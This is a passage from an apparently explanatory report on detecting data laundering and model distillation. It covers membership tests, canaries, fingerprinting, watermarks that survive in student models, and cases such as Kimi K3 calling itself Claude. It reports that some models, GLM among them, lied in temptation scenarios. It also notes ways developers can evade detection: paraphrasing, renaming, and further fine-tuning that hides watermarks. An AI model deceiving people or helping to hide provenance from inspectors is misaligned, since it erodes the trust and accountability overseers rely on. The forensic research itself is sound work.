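When the teacher had trained on every image in the disputed collection, the test was right nearly 100% of the time, while the record-level tests stayed close to chance. Accuracy was 83% with only 600 disputed images and 1,200 reference images on the smallest dataset. It was about 92% when the teacher had trained on 30% of the disputed collection.

The 30% in this last result is a share of the inspector's collection, not of the teacher's training data. For example, an artist might bring 1,000 pictures, of which the developer used 300. Each teacher trained only on images from the dataset in dispute, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trace would survive if D were a small share of the teacher's training data, such as 1%, as it would be in most laundering cases.

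The other difficulty is finding a reference collection. Li and colleagues could split each dataset at random, so the two halves differed only in the particular images they contained. An artist would need a second set of pictures, similar in subject and style, that the developer had certainly never used. If the artist's published work was brighter than the unpublished work, for example, and the student produced bright images, the test could show a match even without any training on either set. The method also requires access to the student's internals, because it takes its image features from them.

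The near-perfect accuracy also comes from fewer independent cases than it seems to, because the 50 collections of training images that Li's group tested for each student overlapped a lot and all came from the same teacher's data. The group turned the record-level tests into collection-level tests by counting how many images crossed a threshold, which discards much of a weak signal. With 5,000 images on each side, even an AUC of 0.52 would be more than three standard errors above chance. Averaging the record-level scores might therefore have revealed more than the group's comparison suggests.

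### Canaries in synthetic text

Someone who controls D before anyone trains on it can avoid having to find a fair reference collection by using canaries, which are artificial records made to be planted in a dataset and tested for later. For example, the owner writes 1,000 canaries, plants 500 chosen at random and keeps the rest secret. The two halves differ only by chance, so the owner can use the unplanted canaries to measure how often a test gives a false positive.

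In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on data containing canaries and used the models to generate synthetic text. Their membership tests, which had access only to that text and not to the models, performed significantly better than chance at identifying which canaries were in the training data.

Meeus and colleagues also found that the usual canaries work badly when the test uses only the text a model generates. To test a model directly, researchers often plant strange or random text, because a model that has memorised it gives it a far higher probability than one that hasn't. But a model asked for ordinary film reviews is unlikely to write anything like a random string, so the canary hardly affects its output. The team therefore designed canaries with an ordinary beginning and an improbable ending. The beginning resembles text that the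 model is likely to write, which gives the ending a chance to influence what comes next.

These tests examine the synthetic corpus S, which is used to train the student B. A trace of the canary in S may not survive in B, but if S contains no trace, B can't have received the canary through S. A developer could also remove the improbable endings by paraphrasing the text. Canaries can't help with data already in circulation, which includes most of the material now in dispute.

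### What a negative result means

"No trace" means something different in each of these experiments:

| Experiment | What the test didn't find | What was present or could have been |
|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, distilled classifiers | A clear record-level trace of many records | Record-level traces of others, nearly as strong as in the teacher |
| Zhang and colleagues, at a 1% false positive rate | A record-level trace of about 98% of the records | A weak signal across the whole set |
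| Borkar and colleagues, teacher-specific passages | Exact recitation of all but 18 | Unusually low loss on the others |
| Li and colleagues, lyrics | A clear difference in loss on the originals | A record-level trace of the rewritten versions |
| Li and colleagues, one-step image models | A record-level trace, using three tests | A distributional trace |
| Meeus and colleagues, random canaries | More than a faint trace in the synthetic text | Memorisation in the model that wrote it |

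None of these experiments showed that a student was free of distributional traces of the data its teacher used. The image test missed some of the smaller collections, but a larger sample might have revealed them. Only a provable guarantee, such as differential privacy, can limit what any test could find about a single record.

An inspector who reports a negative result should show that the test could have given a positive one. The most direct way is to launder part of D, using a teacher and student as similar to the suspect's as possible, and run the same test on that student. If the test does not detect D there either, a negative result on the suspect model is no evidence of compliance. Even one such trial would be expensive for a large language model, and the inspector would have to guess how the developer made the synthetic text.

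## Statistical tests for whether a model learned from another

An inspector who can't find D in a student may still be able to show that the student learned from a particular teacher. That settles a complaint about the use of the teacher's outputs, but not a complaint about the use of D. The evidence can be passive signals, which are similarities to the teacher that nobody planted, or a watermark, which the teacher's owner has to plant before the student's developer collects any text.

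### Passive signals

The passive signals differ in how much access they require:

| Signal | Needed from the suspect model | Needed from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Word choice and formatting | Text | Text |
| Shared errors | Answers to test questions | Answers to the same questions |
| High probability for the teacher's text | Token probabilities | Text |
| High probability for the suspect's text | Text | Token probabilities |
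| Reasoning patterns | Written working, or token probabilities | Written working |
| Agreement on inputs built from the suspect's parameters | Weights | Outputs |

Models have recognisable styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They trained a classifier on most of the answers to identify which model wrote each one, then tested it on the rest. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Vocabulary accounts for much of this. Characteristic phrases included "certainly" and "overall" for GPT-4o, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. A classifier given each answer's words in random order was still right 88.9% of the time, and one given only the formatting, such as headings and bullet points, reached 73.1%. Accuracy was 91.4% when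 another model paraphrased all the answers first, so a teacher's text can remain recognisable after it is rewritten.

Some of this style passes to student models. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. They take this as a sign that each copy kept its teacher's style. They are probably right, but training two copies on any two different datasets might also make them possible to tell apart. A stronger test would be to train the classifier on the teachers' answers and check whether it matches each student to its own teacher.

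Shared errors can be stronger evidence that one model learned from another than shared correct answers, since good models tend to agree on correct answers anyway. Suppose two unrelated models both get a four-option question wrong. If the three wrong options were equally tempting, the models would pick the same one a third of the time. But if one option attracted 70% of all mistakes and the others 15% each, the models would pick the same one 53.5% of the time. An inspector therefore needs to know how often unrelated models make the same mistakes before treating a match as evidence of copying.

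Probabilities allow a finer comparison, and the inspector needs them from only one of the two models. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes DistillTrace, a test for models that handle images as well as text. It measures whether a candidate teacher assigns unusually high probabilities to the suspect's outputs. The teacher's owner can compute these probabilities privately and needs only text from the suspect.

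Reasoning patterns matter to these tests because a reasoning model writes a lot before it answers. On one set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek's R1 averaged about 5,100 words per problem with its working and 284 without it. The working can also show more of a model's habits, such as when it checks a step or starts again, than a short final answer can.

### Comparing a suspect with its predecessor

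One probability test picks the candidate teacher whose text the suspect model predicts best, but it works badly because some teachers write text that any model predicts well. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried it on students of three known teachers. It never picked the right teacher for the students of two of them.

Their solution is to compare the suspect with a reference model, usually an earlier model from the same family. Let $y_T$ be candidate teacher $T$'s answer to prompt $x$, and let $\ell$ be a model's average loss per token on that answer. The candidate's score is

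$$f_T(x)=\ell_{\text{reference}}(x,y_T)-\ell_{\text{suspect}}(x,y_T)$$

Suppose the suspect model has a loss of 1.2 on one teacher's answers and 1.5 on another's. The simple test picks the first teacher because that loss is lower. If the reference model's losses are 1.3 and 1.9, the suspect's loss is 0.1 lower than the reference model's on the first teacher's answers and 0.4 lower on the second's, so the reference-based test picks the second teacher.

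Rawat and colleagues made 24 students by fine-tuning small models on about a thousand answers each, and kept the 19 that had improved on their base models. The test identified the right teacher out of four candidates for all 19. It also identified R1 out of ten candidates as the teacher of seven public models known to have learned from it, including the six that DeepSeek released. In one trial, the test identified the teacher of a student trained on only 32 of that teacher's answers.

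But in these trials the true teacher was always among the candidates. In a real investigation, the suspect may not have learned from any of them. To allow for this, the test identifies a teacher only if the gap between the two highest average scores is large enough. With a threshold chosen to suit the 19 students, the test was correct in 85.5% of their cases. With the same threshold, it was correct in 53.6% of cases for the seven public models, barely better than a coin toss, since the true teacher was among the candidates in exactly half the cases.

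A stricter version requires a statistically significant gap on two separate sets of prompts, with the same teacher in first place on both. To count false accusations, Rawat's group removed the true teacher from the list, so that any teacher the test named was the wrong one:

| True teacher | Students correctly flagged | Wrong teacher named, threshold set using other students of the true teacher | Wrong teacher named, threshold set without any of them |
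|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The signal's strength depends much more on the teacher than on the student. Llama, the only one of the three teachers that doesn't write out long reasoning, left a signal too weak to detect reliably. An inspector should therefore distil a few students from the teacher in question and use them to set the threshold. On the public models, the test with a threshold set this way was correct in 26 of 28 cases, though all of those models had the same teacher.

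The method also depends on a good reference model. For students built on an instruction-tuned Llama model, replacing the reference with a version without instruction tuning made the test fail for every student of GPT-OSS-120B. The inspector also needs token probabilities from both the suspect and the reference, although the paper describes the method as needing only "black-box access".

Hidden reasoning is a more serious obstacle. When Rawat and colleagues scored only R1's final answers, leaving out its reasoning, the test didn't identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven public models. Many commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning. The companies that own these models have the full text and could run the test themselves, but an outside inspector would need their cooperation. Even then, a student that learned only from summaries might not show the same signal.

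The paper also describes a narrower test, based on the unusual number of characters from outside the basic English set that OpenAI's o1 and o3 use. It measures how much worse a model predicts o1's text, relative to its reference, when plain codes replace those characters. The difference was between 0.057 and 0.073 in four students of o1 and at most 0.037 in nine models with no expected link to o1, but it was still statistically significant in three of those nine. With enough text, a test can detect a tiny similarity that has nothing to do with distillation, so the size of the similarity matters as well as its significance.

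### Training models for comparison

In *Poster*, a short preliminary study, Chen and Du (2026) tailor their test to one teacher and one suspect. They adapt the likelihood ratio attack, a method for detecting single records, which Jagielski's group also used. Half of the shadow models learn from the teacher's written reasoning. The other half learn from reference answers, so they are known not to have learned from the teacher. All the shadow models start from the same base model as the suspect and train in the same way.

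For each of 500 questions, Chen and Du measure how well a model predicts the teacher's reasoning. They then calculate a likelihood ratio for each question, as in the original attack, but compare distilled shadow models with innocent ones. The suspect's total score $\Lambda$ is the sum of the logs of these ratios. The two kinds of model overlapped heavily on a single question, with an AUC of 0.672, but the total scores separated them completely.

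The p-value comes from counting. If $k$ of the $M$ innocent shadow models have a total at least as high as the suspect's, then

$$p=\frac{1+k}{M+1}$$

With 50 innocent shadow models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or just under 0.02. The test caught every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02. Reaching 0.001 would take 999 innocent shadow models, which is feasible for the small models in this study but not for a large commercial one.

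The study used one pair of small models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama base for the suspects. It also assumed that the suspect had trained on questions from the inspector's list. The teacher's owner might be able to ensure this by drawing the list from logs of the suspect developer's queries. A more basic limitation is that the innocent models had learned only from reference answers. A suspect trained on a different model's reasoning might also score well above them, and the test would then identify the wrong teacher. An inspector could reduce this risk by training some of the innocent models on other teachers' reasoning.

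Paraphrasing weakened the signal. When suspect models were trained on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning, their totals fell into the gap between the two groups. With 20 shadow models of each kind, the test still flagged all of these suspects at the 0.05 significance level.

Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, offer a way to check whether a suspect trained on a given question when the teacher's answer is unavailable. They found that a student is more certain of each token it writes when answering a question from its training set. Their test has the student answer, always choosing the most probable token, and takes the probabilities $p_i$ of the first 300 tokens. The score is

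$$\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{300}(1-p_i)^{0.6}$$

where $E$ is the number of those tokens with a probability below 1. A low score suggests that the student has seen the question.

The test's AUC was 0.855 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on S1, a set of reasoning problems. Existing tests scored between 0.435 and 0.552 on the same student, close to guessing, mostly because they measure the probability of the question, while a student learns to predict the answers. Averaging the log-probabilities of the student's own output gave 0.753, so much of the improvement comes from looking at the output. Across three model sizes and three datasets, the test's AUC ranged from 0.562 to 0.918. In the best case, it caught 47% of the training questions at a 1% false positive rate.

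A match doesn't identify the teacher, because another model may have answered the same question. But if an owner's logs show that one customer asked 10,000 unusual questions, and the test suggests that the customer's model trained on many of them, the match would be hard to explain without the owner's model.

Other tests rank candidate teacher models or produce a score without an error rate. Chen and Du put the method from *Who Taught You That?*, a 2025 paper by Wadhwa and colleagues, in this category. A ranking can guide an investigation, but it always puts some model first, even if none of the candidates was the teacher.

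### Using the student's weights

Many developers publish their models' weights, which lets an inspector design inputs for a particular suspect model. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) do this for image models in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*. Their inspector has no training data and can query the candidate teachers but cannot inspect their internals.

For an image classifier, the inspector trains a generator to produce images that the student labels confidently. The images must also match averages that many image classifiers store from training, so that they affect the student's internal layers roughly as real images would. The inspector then shows the images to the student and every candidate teacher, and picks the candidate whose probabilities are closest to the student's. With 100 images, this method found the right teacher 87% of the time among four candidates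 on CIFAR-10, and 75% of the time among three on the larger ImageNet dataset.

The method was more accurate for text-to-image models. Shi and colleagues gave an empty prompt to three known teacher models and ten public student models trained from them. With 50 or more images, comparing the outputs identified the right teacher every time. A yes-or-no version, tested on ten true student-teacher pairs and twenty false ones, was right 86% of the time with 50 images and 80% with 100. Always answering "no" would have been right 67% of the time.

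The classifier test becomes unreliable when the teacher has less than half the weight in the student's training loss, because the student's outputs can then be as close to those of an unrelated model as to its teacher's. In Mansurov's data laundering experiment, a teacher weight of only 0.1 nearly doubled the student's score on the prohibited benchmark. A student may well be able to benefit from a teacher without resembling it enough for this test to detect the link. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two studies used different kinds of model and Shi and colleagues left language models to later work.

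### Other reasons for a resemblance

Every one of these tests measures a resemblance, and two models can resemble each other for reasons other than one having taught the other.

The most direct alternative to copying is a shared ancestor. Two developers may start from the same open model, or both may learn from a third one. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier could tell the two models apart 96.5% of the time before the fine-tuning but only 59.8% of the time afterwards, where guessing would give 50%. An inspector with only these two models who suspected one developer of copying the other would have found what looked like strong evidence, even though neither model had learned from the other.

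Those dialogues came from UltraChat, a public dataset, so common data is another possible explanation for the resemblance. A developer who downloads such a dataset may never have queried ChatGPT or accepted its terms of use. Under the lineage reading of a rule against training on ChatGPT's outputs, the resulting model still breaches the rule, so the resemblance would be fair evidence of a breach but not of who collected the text. Human writing can also make models resemble each other, because most large models train on overlapping copies of the web, including Wikipedia. This overlap mainly affects the content of answers and their errors, and is less likely to explain shared formatting habits.

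AI-written web pages make it hard to tell distillation from training on public data. People publish text from chat models without labelling it, and developers collect it with other web pages. A new model could pick up a popular chatbot's characteristic phrases this way even if its developer tried to exclude synthetic data. Comparing the suspect with its predecessor doesn't rule this out, because the predecessor was trained on an older copy of the web that contained less of this text. The improvement measured by the reference-based test could therefore come partly from newer web pages. A better comparison would be an unrelated model trained on web pages from the same period by a developer known not to have used the teacher.

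An intermediate model can also make a test identify the wrong source. If A taught M and M taught the suspect, the suspect may resemble A even though its developer used only M. If M isn't among the candidates, a test that must select one will probably select A. Rawat and colleagues say they don't know which model their test would identify if one model wrote the training text and another paraphrased it. They also warn that today's candidate teachers may have learned from one another, which makes it hard to build a trial with a known answer.

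Resemblance between two models' outputs does not show which model learned from the other. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which model wrote an answer, leaving GPT-4o out of the training. When they gave it GPT-4o's answers, it attributed 55.9% of them to Phi-4, a later Microsoft model trained on a lot of synthetic data. The classifier had to choose one of the models it was trained to recognize, and its choice did not indicate whether GPT-4o or Phi-4 came first. Release dates can often settle the direction, though a developer may use a model as a teacher internally long before releasing it.

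Inspectors can test alternative explanations for a resemblance by including them in the comparison. If the accused developer attributes the resemblance to a public dataset, the inspector can train a model on that dataset and see whether it scores as high as the suspect model. A low p-value from a comparison with models that have no link to the teacher at all doesn't rule out this explanation.

### Base rates

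Suppose that 5 of 100 released models learned from a certain teacher. A test that catches 90% of such students and falsely flags 5% of other models will flag, on average, 4.5 of the guilty models and 4.75 of the 95 innocent ones. Slightly fewer than half of the roughly nine accusations will be right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the models is guilty, the share of accusations that are right is

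$$\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

The result depends heavily on the false positive rate and on how many of the models were guilty to begin with:

| Guilty models among 100 | True positive rate | False positive rate | Guilty models flagged | Innocent models flagged | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 5% | 4.5 | 4.75 | 49% |
| 5 | 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 0.95 | 83% |
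| 5 | 45% | 0.1% | 2.25 | 0.095 | 96% |
| 50 | 90% | 5% | 45 | 2.5 | 95% |

A test that misses more than half of the models that learned from another can therefore be much better for making accusations than one that catches nearly all of them. The last row covers models already suspected for some other reason, such as unusual activity in a teacher's query logs. The same test's accusations are right half the time when an inspector runs it on every model, but 95% of the time when it is run only on these suspected models.

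These calculations hold only if the false positive rate measured in the laboratory also applies to released models. It may not, because released models are more likely to share ancestors and data than the innocent models in most experiments. When Rawat and colleagues set their threshold without the true teacher's other students, their test named the wrong teacher for 5 of 19 students (26%). If the test flagged innocent models at that rate, it would flag 25 of the 95, and at most one accusation in six would be correct.

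Testing each model against many teachers increases the chance of a false match. At a 5% false positive rate per comparison, a model compared with ten unrelated teachers has about a 40% chance of falsely matching at least one, if the errors are independent. Running a second test on the flagged models helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. A style classifier and a probability test could both flag a model because it shares an ancestor with the suspected teacher, and their agreement would then add little evidence.

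### Watermarks that survive in a student

A teacher's owner can avoid most of these difficulties by watermarking the teacher's outputs. In a typical scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which next tokens the system favours. One version uses them to pick a random half of the vocabulary at each position and makes those tokens slightly more likely. Other versions leave the teacher's probabilities unchanged on average and use the key to make the random choice among tokens. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can detect that favoured tokens appear more often than they would by chance.

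*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that student models trained on watermarked text pick up a trace of the watermark. The test counts how many tokens in the student's own text are ones the watermark key favours. If the key favours half the vocabulary, a model that never trained on the watermarked text should use favoured tokens about half the time. Among 100,000 independent tokens, a share of 51% would be more than six standard deviations above half. Repeated passages in real text are not independent, so the test counts each combination of a token and its context only once.

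Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, from a team at Meta that includes Sander, found that this test often misses the mark, and proposed another. It uses only the suspect's text, about a million tokens of it, and works like this:

1. Have the teacher answer a set of questions under the real key, then again under each of 999 decoy keys that the owner never used.
2. For each key, calculate the average direction in which training on those answers would move the parameters of a small, fixed model.
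3. Calculate the same direction for the suspect's answers to similar questions.
4. Remove the directions that unwatermarked models have in common, since these come from the subject matter and from ordinary language.
5. Rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's.

If the real key ranks first, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students for each of three versions of the watermark, using 24 different base models and a DeepSeek teacher that wrote out its working on mathematics problems. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the two tests caught these shares of the students:

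| Preceding tokens used by the watermark | Sander's test | Chang's test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 79% |
| 2 | 12% | 66% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 45% |

Longer contexts recur less often, so Sander's test has less to count. Most of the students that Chang's test missed had failed to learn the mathematics. As a check, the group trained 50 students on unmarked text from the same teacher, and the test flagged none of them.

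A watermark gives stronger proof than a passive signal because the key is random. Shared ancestors, common human writing and similar training methods don't make a model's text more likely to match that key than any of 999 others. The owner must have fixed the key before seeing the suspect's text, though, and could prove this by depositing a sealed copy with a third party. A match doesn't show how the marked text reached the student, since a developer could have collected it innocently if people had posted enough of it on the web.

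The mark is also hard to detect in a large or varied training set. With the three-token watermark, Chang's test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the student's training text carried the mark, though it detected over 90% of students once the share reached 75%. Those training sets had only 1,900 examples, so it is unclear how the test would perform on model B from the earlier chain, where 10% of the training text was 10 billion tokens.

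The inspector also has to test the student on the right subject. At a 1% false positive rate, the test detected 83% of one group of students when it used problems from the collection they had trained on, 38% when it used a different set of mathematics problems, 4% when it used coding questions, and 1% when it used general conversation.

Further training can hide the watermark in the student's text. After more fine-tuning on unwatermarked reasoning text, the test detected 1% of students at a 1% false positive rate, even with the watermark that was easiest to detect. An older test that uses the student's weights and the original watermarked training text still detected 82% of them, so the watermark had survived in the parameters. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems did much less to hide it.

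All of this works only if the owner marked the text before the student's developer collected it. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026. Those watermarks can't help with text collected from earlier, unmarked models.

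## Released models that resemble another developer's model

Outsiders who look for signs of distillation in a released model can usually examine only its answers. The simplest sign, and the one they report most often, is that the model names a competitor's product when asked who it is. DeepSeek's V3 has answered that it is ChatGPT, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi".

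### Models that give another model's name

Both examples come from *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a LessWrong post that tested 102 models on 32 questions and greetings, in English and Chinese, with no system prompt. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale gave another model's name 77% of the time, Kimi K2.5 39% and DeepSeek V3 16%. The post gives both 36 and 38 as the number of models that did this at least once.

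A larger study, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, covered 190 models and eight languages, with 320 answers per model to short questions such as "Who are you?". About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once in 320 answers, but the median model did so less than 1% of the time. The overall rate was about 8%, so a minority of models must account for most of the wrong names.

That minority includes models from outside China, and models from several countries occasionally give the wrong name. In the larger sweep, an OpenAI model answered in Chinese that Anthropic had developed it, a Google model answered in Japanese that it was GPT-4o, and a model from the French developer Mistral claimed to be OpenAI's GPT. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. If a wrong name proved distillation, the second answer would prove that Anthropic had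 distilled DeepSeek. The likelier explanation, which both posts give in some form, is that models learn from the web what AI assistants are usually called, and in Chinese text that name is often DeepSeek.

A model that always gives the same wrong name is harder to explain this way. When Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but the names were spread over more than a dozen identities. The sweep's author takes consistency as support for distillation, and it is better evidence than one screenshot. But the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo call themselves ChatGPT just as consistently. Ai2, the American non-profit that develops OLMo, publishes its training data, so anyone can look for the source of the name. Outsiders can't do the same for Kimi because Moonshot's data is private.

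The rate also depends on how thoroughly a developer has trained the model to give its own name. Qwen2.5 models often gave wrong names in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese, probably because Alibaba, their developer, had concentrated on Chinese. A wrong name may therefore be a sign of carelessness more than of copying. A developer that distils on purpose can replace "Claude" with its own product's name throughout the data before training, so a correct name is no evidence that the developer didn't copy.

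How often a model gives a wrong name can also depend on which company serves it. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names significantly more often through Google's cloud service than through Anthropic's own.

### DeepSeek's style

A teacher model's style is harder to remove than its name. *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Bitton, Bitton and Nisan of Copyleaks, 2025) describes three classifiers trained to recognise text from four model families (Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's). A text counted as a match only when all three classifiers agreed. On new text from those families, 99.88% of matches were correct. DeepSeek-R1 belongs to none of the four, but 74.2% of its texts matched OpenAI's.

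The 99.88% figure doesn't apply to R1, because it measures how well the classifiers separate model families they already know. Microsoft names GPT-4o as the teacher of its Phi-4 model, but the classifiers almost completely missed this link, reaching no agreement on 99.3% of Phi-4's texts. Sun and colleagues' classifier, by contrast, assigned more than half of GPT-4o's answers to Phi-4. The classifiers' results therefore don't simply reflect which model taught which. Copyleaks also sells software for detecting AI-written text, so a striking result about DeepSeek helps advertise its product.

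Sam Paech, who runs the model-testing site EQ-Bench, used word frequencies instead. He listed the words and phrases that each model overuses in creative writing and treated the presence or absence of each one as an inherited trait. A program for drawing evolutionary trees then placed models with many shared traits close together. The updated R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025 appeared near Google's Gemini models, whereas the first R1 had been nearer to OpenAI's. Paech, who had no obvious commercial stake in the answer, suggested that DeepSeek had switched from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's for its synthetic data.

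His tree gives no probability of error, and it has to place every model next to another, even if the two are unrelated. It also treats shared traits as inherited from a parent model, although words can also spread between models through web pages that every developer collects. The change in position between two versions of R1 is more informative than either position alone, because both versions were probably trained on mostly the same pages.

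### Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, and within a week the White House accused the company of distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, Berczi and Kim (2026) report asking K3 who it was ten times on 17 July, with no system prompt. It answered Claude four times and Kimi six times.

With ten runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. Three days later, the model answered "Kimi" to the same question all ten times, and it never claimed to be Claude in 40 answers across several versions of the test. If the rate had still been 40%, the chance of ten correct answers in a row would have been only 0.6%. An outsider who began testing on 20 July would have found no claims to be Claude. Berczi and Kim suspect that Moonshot changed something in the service.

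They also describe a study by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. When Greenblatt wrote the start of K3's answer for it, K3 sometimes completed the answer with a dated product code for a Claude model, which programmers use to request a particular version. Claude models never give these codes when describing themselves, so K3 is unlikely to have learned this from Claude's ordinary answers. The codes appear in public software and in the records returned with each paid query. It would be much more incriminating if K3 had learned them from those records. Most of K3's claims to be Claude came in response to a single phrasing of the question. Comparison models from Qwen and OpenAI made no such claims in 48 samples each.

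Berczi and Kim's main experiment tested whether there was anything behind the name. They gave seven models a one-line system prompt assigning an identity, such as "You are Claude", and measured what else changed. For K3 and for GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, they counted four habits of style in scenarios that tempted the model to lie. The figures are percentages of responses:

| Model | Phrases like "I want to be direct with you" | "Genuinely" | "I appreciate" | Em dash |
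|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88 | 92 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 37 | 0 | 92 |
| GLM, no identity | 12 | 28 | 11 | 54 |
| GLM told it is Claude | 42 | 69 | 61 | 93 |
| K3, no identity | 11 | 56 | 21 | 95 |
| K3 told it is Claude | 11 | 48 | 23 | 92 |

GLM has evidently learned something about how Claude talks, but its imitation is partly exaggerated. When told that it is Claude, it uses "I appreciate" in 61% of responses and em dashes in 93%, while Sonnet rarely uses either in the same test. GLM could just as easily have picked this up from text about Claude or from another version of Claude as from training on Sonnet's answers. K3's style barely changes when it is told that it is Claude, and its use of the phrase that best separates Claude from GPT-5.2 is much closer to GPT-5.2's. Berczi and Kim chose the four habits by hand and call the analysis exploratory. They also didn't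 compare K3 with Fable 5, the model named in the accusation, so K3 could differ from Sonnet and still have learned from Fable.

Without controls, some of the other results could be mistaken for evidence that a model resembles Claude. GLM lied in 63% to 69% of the scenarios with no system prompt and in 22% when told it was Claude. Telling GLM it was ChatGPT, or just a helpful assistant, also cut the rate to between 20% and 40%, so the drop does not show that GLM inherited Claude's honesty. K3 almost never lied under any name, which matches Claude and GPT-5.2 equally well.

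According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted*, a 2026 paper found that K3's written reasoning closely resembled that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on some prompts, though its researchers write that the resemblance "cannot causally establish distillation".

Other observers point to K3's weaknesses. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) notes that K3 lags well behind the best American models in cyber skills and mathematics, and suggests that both gaps could be signs of distillation. Distillation could cause the gap in cyber skills if Fable refuses hacking tasks, because a student model would then have no good answers to copy. Zvi Mowshowitz finds this idea interesting in *On Kimi K3*, his review of the model, but also quotes a rival suggestion that Moonshot may just have left cyber tasks out of the training data.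 The argument from mathematics is weaker. R1's student models gained a great deal in mathematics from its written working, so a heavily distilled model ought to be good at it.

### DeepSeek's explanation

DeepSeek stated in the supplementary material to its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 that it had pretrained the base model for V3 and R1 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and had not deliberately added synthetic data. But it had noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and it acknowledged that the base model might have learned indirectly from other powerful models this way. DeepSeek also told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

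Training on ChatGPT answers scraped from the web is a good explanation for V3 calling itself ChatGPT. By 2024 the web contained many such answers, some of which gave the name, and models from developers not accused of wrongdoing have made the same mistake. Scraped answers could also explain some of R1's stylistic resemblance to OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek's statement does less to explain why models give a wrong name at such different rates. Other developers collect much the same web pages, yet the median model gives a wrong name less than 1% of the time, while V3 did so 16% of the time. DeepSeek may have put less effort into teaching V3 its name, but that is an assumption its statement doesn't include.

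The web-page explanation is weakest for the move towards Gemini. DeepSeek described the May 2025 release as a minor upgrade and credited the improvement to post-training, the tuning that follows pretraining. The statement about web pages in V3's pretraining doesn't cover what DeepSeek used in post-training. The change may have another innocent cause, since new training methods can shift a model's vocabulary without a new teacher model.

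Outsiders can't check any of this without the corpus, which DeepSeek has not published. In its statement, DeepSeek denies only that anyone deliberately put text from OpenAI's models into the base model. It accepts that such text went in, which is perhaps more important than the denial.

### Moonshot's explanation

Moonshot AI told Chinese media in July 2026 that K3's gains came from its architecture. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* names two new components, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, which are meant to improve how information moves along a text and through the model's layers. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is divided into 896 "experts", or sub-networks, of which it uses only 16 at a time. The launch announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, claims that these changes "together with refined training and data recipes" made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computation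 into capability.

*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, responded sarcastically on X. He pointed out that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days.

Architecture and size could explain much of K3's general ability. Mowshowitz cites a preliminary, unofficial estimate that puts K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, so there may be no surprising jump for distillation to explain. He still thinks K3 learned from Claude, probably mostly from Fable, but that this falls far short of fully explaining its ability.

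K3's architecture affects how efficiently it learns, but it can't explain why K3 called itself Claude or produced Claude's product codes. The name has to come from the training data, which the launch announcement covers only with the word "recipes". The comparison with K2 doesn't help Moonshot's case either, because K2 also called itself Claude. If both models learned from Claude, K3 could be 2.5 times as efficient as K2 and still have learned a good deal from Claude.

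Xian's point about timing is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot pretrained K3 on Fable's answers, but it doesn't rule out fine-tuning, because a developer can pretrain a model over months and then fine-tune it on a teacher's answers in the last few days. DeepSeek distilled six student models from R1 with only about 800,000 samples. The timing also doesn't rule out training on earlier Claude models, and K2.5 was introducing itself as Claude before Fable was public.

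Moonshot has since released K3's weights, so outsiders can now measure the probabilities that K3 gives to a candidate teacher's text. Rawat and colleagues' test would normally use an earlier model from the same family as the reference. Here that would be K2 or K2.5. If those models had already learned from Claude, the test would subtract part of the signal it is meant to detect.

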